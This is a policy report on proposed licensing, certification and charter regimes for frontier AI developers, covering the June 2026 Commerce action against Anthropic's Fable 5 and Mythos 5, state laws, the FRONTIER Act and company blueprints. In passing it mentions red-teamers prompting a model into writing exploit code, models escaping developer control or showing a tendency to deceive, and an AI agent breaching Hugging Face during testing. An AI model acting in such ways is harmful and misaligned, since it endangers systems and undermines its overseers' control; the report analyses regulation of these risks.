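# Criteria for Licensing or Certifying Frontier AI Developers, and Whether They Capture Social Effects

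## Licences, certificates and charters for AI developers

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Laws and bills mostly identify these companies by their computing power and revenue. No general US law requires them to get permission before training a model or putting it on sale. Since at least 2023, legislators, researchers and some of the companies have proposed conditions that developers would have to meet first. In June 2026, the US government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market for more than two weeks, although it had no AI licensing law to rely on.

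Most proposed conditions concern compliance with existing law, the safety of the model or the company's finances. But AI that hundreds of millions of people use also has social effects. These are changes in how groups live, work, relate or govern themselves that arise from an activity at scale rather than from one traceable accident. It is much less settled whether conditions of entry can take account of jobs, relationships, public opinion and communities. This depends partly on what an authority decides about, when it decides and what it may refuse.

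### Five instruments

People use "licensing" loosely for several arrangements that give an authority very different powers.

| Instrument | What it is | What the authority can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Permission from a public authority without which an activity is unlawful | The activity itself |
| Certification | A statement by a qualified body that a developer or model meets a published standard | The statement; if certification is voluntary, the developer may carry on without it |
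| Registration | An entry in an official list, which the developer gets by supplying information | Very little, beyond an incomplete filing |
| Approval of a single model | Permission to release one named product | That product, while the company's others stay on sale |
| Charter | A licence that a company holds as a whole, with lasting terms on how its owners and managers run it | The company's place in the trade, and later changes that would break the terms |

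Official names do not always follow these lines. An aircraft maker needs a "type certificate" for a new design before airlines can put it into ordinary service, so the certificate is an approval of a single model. Writing about AI blurs the terms too. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, described licensing as a system in which developers register with a government body that then requires certain practices of them. This is registration with duties attached, and it amounts to a licence only if the body can refuse to register a developer. One proposal for a national AI charter would apply the idea of a bank charter to AI developers.

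An authority can approve or refuse a company, a model or an outside assessor. A refused company cannot do the work at all, while a developer whose model is refused can keep working but cannot release that model. California's SB 813 follows the third design, in which the authority decides who may inspect developers but does not rule on the developers themselves. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts private assessors only if the government approves them and keeps the power to act when they fail. The group adds that an independent market for such assessment does not yet exist, so the government would have to do the work at first.

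In Smith's illustration, Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. He would require licences this early because a rival state could steal a model from an insecure site during training, and a check just before release would come too late to prevent that.

The timing of a decision matters as much as its object. An entry criterion is a test that an applicant must pass before admission. A licence condition is a duty that the holder must keep meeting afterwards, or else face a penalty or lose the licence. At renewal or revocation, the authority reviews the permission and may withdraw it. Smith wanted evaluations at intervals during training, before release and after it, because developers keep discovering capabilities and faults in models they have already released. Once a developer has published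 a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make the model work), anyone may hold a copy, and withdrawing permission does not recover those copies. For such models, nearly all of a licence's effect comes from the entry decision.

### Legal, technical and economic tests

Most of the conditions fall into three kinds. One is a legal test of whether the applicant obeys existing law and is fit to hold the licence. An applicant for a driving licence, for example, must be old enough and must not be banned from driving by a court. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be a clean record on fraud or data protection, or a history of truthful reports to regulators.

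In a technical test, examiners look at what a system can do and how well its safeguards work. Before a new airliner carries passengers, engineers test its wings under load and test pilots fly it. In AI the nearest counterpart is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to see whether it will, for example, help with a cyberattack. Smith warned in 2024 that the science of such evaluation was in its infancy, which affects how much a licence could rely on it. AI evaluators lack the settled limits that aircraft examiners test against, and they may find nothing dangerous only because they prompted the model badly.

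An economic test concerns size, solvency, insurance or effect on competition. For example, a bank supervisor may assess whether a new bank holds enough capital to absorb its losses. A rule that covers only companies spending over a certain sum sets a threshold, which is easy to confuse with an economic test. The threshold determines which companies must apply, not whether they pass.

### The United States in summer 2026

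American policy in June and July 2026 was hard to fit into any of these categories. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies, may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they plan to share it with other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners.

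All of this is formally voluntary. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves medicines. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) credits the White House adviser David Sacks with keeping a licensing regime out of the order, because he feared that the biggest laboratories would capture the regulator. By the definitions above, the order does not create a licence, and it does not create a certification against a published standard because the benchmark is secret.

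Ten days later, on the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department acted by another route, sending a letter that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two of the company's models. Anthropic had released them on 9 June as versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of partners doing defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon had since found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. On 26 June Commerce allowed a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5, all of them American according to Chatham House's *The US government's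 latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). It withdrew the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

OpenAI faced the same pressure without receiving a letter. On 26 June it launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked for this. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reproduces the company's statement, along with an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

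Anthropic did face a licence requirement, in a narrow sense. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter was an "is informed" notice, with which Commerce confidentially tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement therefore applied to exports, and it is unclear whether answering a foreigner's question over the internet counts as one. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But a user of Fable 5 never receives the weights or the source code, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The likely reply is that users could distil the model, by sending it huge numbers of questions and training a copy on the answers. The Harvard essay finds this weak, since the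 rules already exempt compiled software that a patient engineer could reverse-engineer.

The letter also cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreign nationals of every country. The essay calls the legal backing novel and uncertain. Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce often sends such letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but that no earlier letter was this broad.

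OpenAI's case fits the definition of a licence less well, because the company described a request, and a request does not make a launch unlawful. Critics answer that the threat behind the request made it effectively compulsory. The Center for American Progress argues that the steps together made a licensing regime, though no single one did, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. ARI likewise calls the June actions a de facto licensing scheme. Objections also came from the political right. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street, asks whether the government now has a kill switch for any laboratory whenever a vulnerability turns up.

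Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, offers a more mechanical explanation, which would hold even without the export letter. The benchmark is classified, so a developer can learn whether its model is "covered" only by coming forward. The government also helps choose the partners who get early access, so a company that stays away gives up a commercial advantage. Reddy acknowledges that a laboratory could decline and the framework could wither, but he finds this unlikely after June, and the GPT-5.6 launch supports his view.

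If this was licensing, it lacked the safeguards that make licensing tolerable to applicants. Commerce had published no criteria. The order keeps the benchmark secret, and the Center for American Progress reports that the administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to release it. Commerce also gave few reasons. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specifics and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. There was no evident route of appeal, although a firm called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Executive Order 14409 creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, which is standard in such orders but awkward for a company that wants to contest a designation.

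On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives from both parties asked Commerce for much of the missing information. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), contains twelve questions, including what criteria would lead Commerce to lift the requirement, on what timetable, who would decide, whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first. A working licensing statute would settle most of these points before anyone applied.

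The government gives a different account. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of asking the company to cooperate, as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Officials told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken the request for a fix seriously enough, but a source close to the company disputed parts of this and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, defended the decision before Congress as based on national security and a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry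 standards*). He also said that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

Outsiders cannot settle who telephoned whom, because the accounts come from anonymous sources with an interest in the answer. Kessler's defence is easier to assess. If the June letter was a step towards standards, then Commerce acted before the standards existed, which is close to what the critics say. The emergency argument is stronger, because a government that believes a model already on sale can help attackers may not have months to write rules. Anthropic accepts much of this. In its statement on the day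 of the letter, it said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts.

"De facto licensing" is therefore accurate about the power to refuse but misleading about almost everything else. The War on the Rocks article distinguishes a body able to evaluate models from the legal power to act on its findings, which the episode conflated. In June the government had some evaluators but relied on export law for the power. The article recommends that Congress create both, and make the power subject to written determinations, strict time limits, proportionality and judicial review. These constraints would also limit the risk that officials abuse their discretion.

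### Regulating the company or the model

Commerce's June letter targeted two named models. A year earlier, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argued that the law should target the company. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office, and it is not a statement of administration policy.

Their case starts with the difficulty of deciding which models to cover. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Around that time, people usually assumed that more training computation meant a more capable model. Then OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its strength from reinforcement learning and from extra computation while answering. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding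 and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Training computation is also hard to measure. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count failed training runs or the computation used to generate artificial training data, and companies could arrange their accounting to stay just under the threshold.

A law could avoid proxies and cover any model that shows a dangerous property, such as a robust tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would create a worse problem, because developers know more about their models than anyone else does and the law would reward them for not looking for such properties.

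Some dangers come from how a company is run rather than from any particular model. A company may fail to protect an algorithm from theft by a foreign state, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal committee meant to prevent both. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare medicines with banks. A drug does not usually become riskier after it is made because of its maker's later actions, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. But a bank's failure can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, so supervisors monitor the bank itself. They liken frontier AI to banking because a widely used system needs constant monitoring against new attacks and its maker keeps changing it.

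They suggest, as an example of a trigger, annual spending of more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development. A company above that threshold would fall under the regime whatever the properties of its models. It might then report periodically on new capabilities, and nobody would need to decide whether a modified model was "new". They leave open what else the regime should require. The requirements could range from disclosure to something like the operating licences and continuous inspections of nuclear power plants, so regulating a company need not mean licensing it.

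The Fable episode gives their argument some support. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model and differ in the safeguards that Anthropic built around it. Anthropic responded to the Amazon report with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says that it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also says that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic has a stake in these results, but if they are right, a ban on two named models left the worrying capability available in other models. The settlement also went well beyond the two models, with Anthropic promising early government access to future models, prompt reports of serious misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. A charter would make these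 promises continuing conditions.

A company-level regime would still have needed somebody to test whether Fable's safeguards held, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a regime would contain rules about models. Its sanctions would also be less targeted than refusing a single model, because revoking a company's licence closes the business and cuts off every customer. An authority may therefore hesitate to revoke a licence at all.

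Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to their spending threshold. Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under it, but they reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related firms as one, and that splitting would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. They say less about what happens when dangerous capabilities spread to companies spending far less than $1 billion. They think rules for the largest developers would still be necessary but no longer enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

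## What current laws and proposals ask of a developer

The idea of licensing frontier developers took its present form in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues. The paper covers models capable enough to threaten public safety and gives three reasons why ordinary product rules would not be enough: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and copies spread quickly once somebody steals or publishes a model. It proposes that experts write safety standards, developers register and report to the government, and a supervisor enforce the standards. The strictest enforcement it discusses is requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop one.

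Nearly every measure in the 2023 paper short of a licence has since reached a statute or a serious bill. No American state requires a frontier developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model, and the main federal bill would license the developers' assessors instead. The paper dealt with severe risks to public safety, and almost every later text has kept to that scope.

### Three state laws

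California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026, and later drafters copied much of its wording. It applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents.

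The act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

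Under SB 53, the developer does its own testing. It must disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators, but it need not use any. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, such as breaking its own published framework, but it cannot block a model's release because the framework is weak.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to register with the state and report incidents within 72 hours.

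Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. It requires developers to undergo an independent compliance audit every year from 2028, according to *United States*, a summary by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Neither of the other two laws requires such an audit. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

A compliance audit checks only whether a company does what its framework promises. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal legislation, distinguishes this from "adequacy assurance", which checks whether the promises are good enough. A company with a weak framework could pass a compliance audit every year. None of the three state laws sets a minimum standard that would prevent this, which ARI regards as their chief weakness.

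### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal text is H.R. 9925, the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It divides developers into three tiers. A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a very large frontier developer, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

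The bill adds up the revenue and spending of affiliated companies, which deals with Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry that developers might split themselves up to stay below a spending threshold. It does less about the worry that dangerous capabilities will become cheap, because it lets Commerce raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

Each tier adds duties to those of the tier below. Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model by the day it releases the model, and must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer must also publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor each year to check its compliance, and send Commerce regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. A very large developer must also retain an "independent verification organisation",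 a private assessor licensed by Commerce, to judge whether its framework and safeguards are adequate. The bill includes both checks that ARI distinguishes, but requires the more demanding one only of the biggest companies.

Large developers would also need a current registration to lawfully develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, and would pay $10,000 for each day they did so without one. Although registration would be mandatory, like a licence, a company would only have to file its names and addresses, its main owners, and people to contact. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, would collect these statements and a fee. The bill gives this official no grounds to reject a company for its owners' record or its past conduct.

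The main entry requirements apply to the assessors. To get a licence, an assessor must show that it is independent of the AI industry and has an adequate plan for assessing developers. It can lose the licence if models it has verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The assessor reports at least every six months. Within 14 days the developer must describe how it will respond to the recommendations, and a week later the assessor gives an opinion on whether that response is enough.

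A bad report goes to Commerce, and a redacted copy goes to the public, but the report does not by itself stop a release. Regulations under the bill could require corrective action, and the Under Secretary would decide when. To stop a model, the Secretary of Commerce would need to issue an emergency order on the ground that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

Before issuing one of these orders, the Secretary normally has to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but may skip this if the danger is too imminent. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days after receiving it to apply for a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order with evidence. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on new findings. Each order must state what would end it, which four House members had to ask Commerce about in June. Only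 the federal district court in Washington can review a final order. Defying an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully is a crime.

An order also covers models derived from the one it names, such as a new system trained largely on its outputs, which is a sensible response to distillation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the section as the only means by which a federal official may restrict a frontier model on these grounds. That limit depends on the reason given, so an export-control letter like the one Anthropic received might still be lawful if Commerce said it was preventing diversion to a foreign military rather than averting an imminent catastrophe.

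The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, with the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and adds help with cyber weapons. The bill also sets a general test of acceptability. Verifiers must judge whether safeguards are good enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The bill does not define or limit the benefits, so a developer could presumably count faster medical research, cheaper services or higher productivity. But the only harm a verifier may count is catastrophic risk, so a verifier could consider the higher output from automating offices but not the loss of office jobs.

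### What would happen to state law

The June draft that preceded the bill would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July version is narrower in subject but has no time limit. It would bar states from imposing or enforcing new substantive requirements for developers on disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. This appears to cover the core of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois audits. States would keep their general laws, their rules for people who use AI systems, and their power to protect children.

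The ban probably doesn't cover a state rule about a developer's effect on employment, because the banned subjects all concern catastrophic risk or safety incidents.

Timing is a more immediate problem. Discussing OpenAI's blueprint for federal law in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology warned that Congress might switch off state laws before their federal replacement could function. The House of Representatives bill has the same defect. Its ban on state rules would take effect immediately, while developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks and commission their first audits. Verification would start even later, a year after Commerce first licensed a verifier with capacity for a client.

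### Who could stop a release

OpenAI's blueprint, published on 2 June 2026, would require developers to submit frontier models to CAISI, the government's evaluation centre, before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend); and progress towards AI that improves itself. Private auditors would check each large developer every year.

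On paper this is the most systematic pre-release test in any of the American proposals, but CAISI could not block a model that did badly. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Khan concludes that the requirement would only be as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allow. She also finds that the text does not define "severe risk", although the evaluations, the whistleblower protections and the liability rules all depend on the term, and that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or self-improvement. The text also leaves the size threshold open. OpenAI accepts that developers should face liability for severe harms without a blanket exemption, but it states this only as a principle and gives no legal standard.

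Anthropic went further eight days later, when it published its Advanced AI Framework alongside *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The essay compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes that a qualified third party test every model above a computing threshold in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could then block or reverse a release if it judged the risk unacceptable, under rules that guard against political favouritism.

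By November Anthropic had turned these ideas into a draft bill and shared it with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a more restricted power to halt models. The rules would cover a developer of very large models once its yearly AI revenue passed $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research passed $1 billion. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review these developers and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. Only Commerce could halt a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control.

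The aircraft comparison fits the November draft badly. A new airliner needs a type certificate before it enters service, so delay and doubt count against the maker. Under the draft, as Baker Botts describes it, a developer can release its model unless the government proves an extreme danger in court. Amodei's list of four areas also includes automated research, but the three grounds for halting a model do not. The company may have judged that Congress would not pass anything stronger, and a court is a reasonable protection after the events of June, but the change still moves the burden of proof from the developer to the government.

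ARI's blueprint gives the largest role to public officials. It covers developers that have started training a model at 10^26 operations and have spent $100 million on training in the past year. Government examiners would test models and inspect companies from the start, with a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Private verifiers could join later. In the final phase, each risk area would have two verifiers, and the government would assign one of them so that developers could not choose both. A senior official could immediately halt development or release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The plan sets no figure for deaths or damage. It would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

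ARI also expects most stops to happen without an emergency order. Each developer would have to state in its framework the conditions under which it would halt, and the regulator would enforce minimum standards for those conditions. If the developer and regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or release would pause until they settled the dispute. Of all the proposals, this comes closest to a continuing licence condition.

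Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system after a serious incident. A covered system must have cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and an operator that offers it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. The bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to third parties, and the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model.

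The White House accord of 29 September gives the government no such power. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with President Trump. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement that focuses on internal and external auditors, with an opening for later regulation. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". The accord may get companies used to outside audits, but signatories could drop them without breaking any law.

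### Certifying the assessors

Ball, who co-wrote the case for regulating companies instead of models, also made an influential argument for private certification. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposed that a public body license private organisations to write standards and certify developers. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would gain protection from tort suits (civil claims for damages) over harm that customers caused by misusing the developers' models.

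A certifier paid by the developers it certifies has a reason to be lenient. Ball proposed letting the public body revoke a certifier's licence, in which case every developer it had certified would lose its protection. Developers would then have a reason to avoid lax certifiers. This incentive depends on the public body noticing the laxity before an accident reveals it. A developer may also accept a small chance of losing its protection in return for several years of easily obtained protection.

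California's SB 813 closely resembled this plan when it began in 2025, and an early version gave certified developers a defence in lawsuits. In the June 2026 version, the standards for assessing AI included "affected populations" as a consideration. Assessors did not have to read that phrase as covering jobs or relationships, and it could have meant only the people at risk from an accident, but it was broad enough to let them consider groups who never used the model. The enacted law dropped the standards for AI itself, which removed any opening for social effects. It contains criteria only for the assessors and does not require any developer to undergo an audit.

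AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in the same year, also focused on auditors. It would have required them to enrol with the state and follow rules on independence and conduct. Both bills address a weakness, since an audit is worth little if anybody can sell one. But vetting auditors alone gives the state no say over what a developer does with their findings.

Few of the federal texts adopt Ball's proposal to give developers immunity in exchange for certification. The FRONTIER Act protects the verifier instead of the developer. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only over death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The sponsors presumably feared that no firm would assess OpenAI or Google if one mistake could ruin it. As a result, a careless verifier mainly risks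 losing its licence.

### The criteria side by side

The table sorts the criteria into legal, technical, economic and social ones, and counts duties to register, disclose and report as legal.

| Text and status in December 2026 | Who is covered | Risks and harm threshold | Who tests | Power to stop a release | Criteria by kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California. In force since January 2026 | Over 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million annual revenue | Weapons help, autonomous cyberattack or crime, loss of control; over 50 killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion damage | The developer | None | Legal: framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection. Technical: risk assessment, security |
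| RAISE Act, New York. Takes effect January 2027 | Close to California | Close to California | The developer | None | Legal: as in California, plus registration. Technical: as in California |
| SB 315, Illinois. Enacted; audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Similar family of frontier risks | The developer, with a yearly outside compliance audit | None | Legal: framework, compliance audit. Technical: risk assessment |
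| FRONTIER Act. In committee; rewrite under way | Three tiers, from 10^26 operations up to $5 billion revenue and $10 billion AI spending over three years | As in California, plus cyber weapons; same figures | Developer, outside auditor, licensed verifier for the largest | Commerce, by emergency order | Legal: registration, reports, audit. Technical: adequacy of safeguards, security |
| OpenAI blueprint. Proposal | Frontier developers; threshold open | Cyber, weapons, loss of control, misalignment, self-improvement; "severe" undefined | CAISI before release; private auditors yearly | None | Legal: reports, audit. Technical: capability tests |
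| Anthropic draft bill. Early private draft | Very large models, plus over $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending a year | Biological weapon, cyberattack, loss of control; over 50 killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion damage | Evaluators registered with Commerce | Commerce, through a federal judge | Legal: safety plans, reports, whistleblower protection. Technical: model tests |
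| ARI blueprint. Proposal | 10^26 operations and $100 million yearly training spending | Weapons, cyber, automated research, harmful manipulation, autonomy; "severe harm", no figure | Government examiners, later with private verifiers | Senior officials, for 72 hours, then a court | Legal: framework, named officer. Technical: capability tests. Partly social: manipulation |
| White House accord. Signed; voluntary | Six companies | Safety in general | Internal and external auditors | None | Technical: safety audits |
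| SB 813, California. Enacted | Assessors only | None set for developers | Private assessors | None | None for developers |

The economic category is empty because revenue and spending, which appear in most rows, serve only as thresholds. The FRONTIER Act would require no capital or insurance, so a company close to insolvency could register on the same terms as a rich one, even though the harms the act is meant to prevent start at $1 billion. The legal criteria are also narrow. They mostly concern publication and honest reporting, and do not test whether the applicant is fit to hold a powerful technology.

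Only ARI's blueprint has a criterion that touches on social effects. It would require developers to test for "harmful manipulation", including large-scale influence operations, particularly those directed by foreign states. This is still a technical test, because examiners would measure whether a model can manipulate people, not how public opinion changes once millions of people use it. The regulator could add areas later, but ARI limits the frameworks to risks directly relevant to public safety or national security, so a test of effects on employment would have to be justified on one of those grounds.

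### What the texts leave out

The other texts are narrow because of how they define harm. Suppose a model led employers to cut 200,000 clerical jobs over two years, costing workers several billion dollars in wages. This would not be a catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act, whatever its size, because it is not a single incident and the model has not helped to make a weapon, committed a crime or escaped control. Lost wages are also probably not damage to "property", which the bill expressly defines to exclude falls in share prices.

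Khan makes a similar point about OpenAI's blueprint, which omits privacy, discrimination, fraud, job displacement and harm to consumers. She thinks this is the most consequential choice in the document. She considers it defensible, because the catastrophes lie in the areas OpenAI chose, but also convenient, because the omitted harms are the ones that impose everyday costs on a company selling a product. General law already covers some of these harms, so whether the omission is a fault depends partly on how well that law deals with them.

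The federal draft of June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, did include worker provisions. Mollenkamp, in Roll Call, described the 269-page draft as focused primarily on model safety and workforce impacts. The FRONTIER Act, which followed seven weeks later, has no worker provisions. Its sponsors, in an announcement carried by Capitol Releases, describe it as an update of only the Commerce-focused portions of the draft, with narrower preemption and sharper rules on audits and reporting.

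The workforce provisions dropped out when the sponsors confined the bill to what the Commerce Department could run, not because a committee voted them down. The narrowing made tactical sense, since a shorter bill passes through fewer committees and gives opponents less to attack, but it also changed what the main federal bill was about. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted in the announcement, called the result "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". That judgement is consistent with the bill having nothing on employment.

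Anthropic deliberately made the same separation, releasing a policy framework for job displacement alongside its testing proposal in June. Amodei treats lasting job loss as dangerous and possibly hard to avoid. He suggests better government statistics on jobs lost to AI, wage insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work, and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. If the demand for labour falls permanently, he suggests long-term income support, which could be funded by taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax. None of these measures would affect whether a particular model goes on sale.

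Congress has made a similar division. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists worker measures separately from frontier safety bills. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a National Workforce Transition Fund for retraining, tuition assistance and grants to employers who keep their staff. He and Senator Mike Rounds have also backed a commission on how Congress should support workers as AI changes the job market. At the local level, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures in November to restrict data centres. Neither the worker proposals nor the ballot measures put conditions on a developer's right to release a model.

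### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and by 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress meets in January, and any bill not passed by then will lapse. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER Act since its referral to two committees on the day it was introduced. By mid-November, the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring.

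Trahan has been rewriting the bill but has not yet published its text. Broadband Breakfast reports that her outline of 19 November would keep state laws that protect people more strongly and override only weaker ones. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. Keeping the stronger state laws would shrink the gap that Khan warned of. It would also remove much of what the industry hoped to gain from a federal law, so the bill may gain Democratic votes but lose Republican ones.

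Other members of Congress want much stricter rules. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a federal agency to protect the public from AI risks. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is promoting his kill switch proposal and drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

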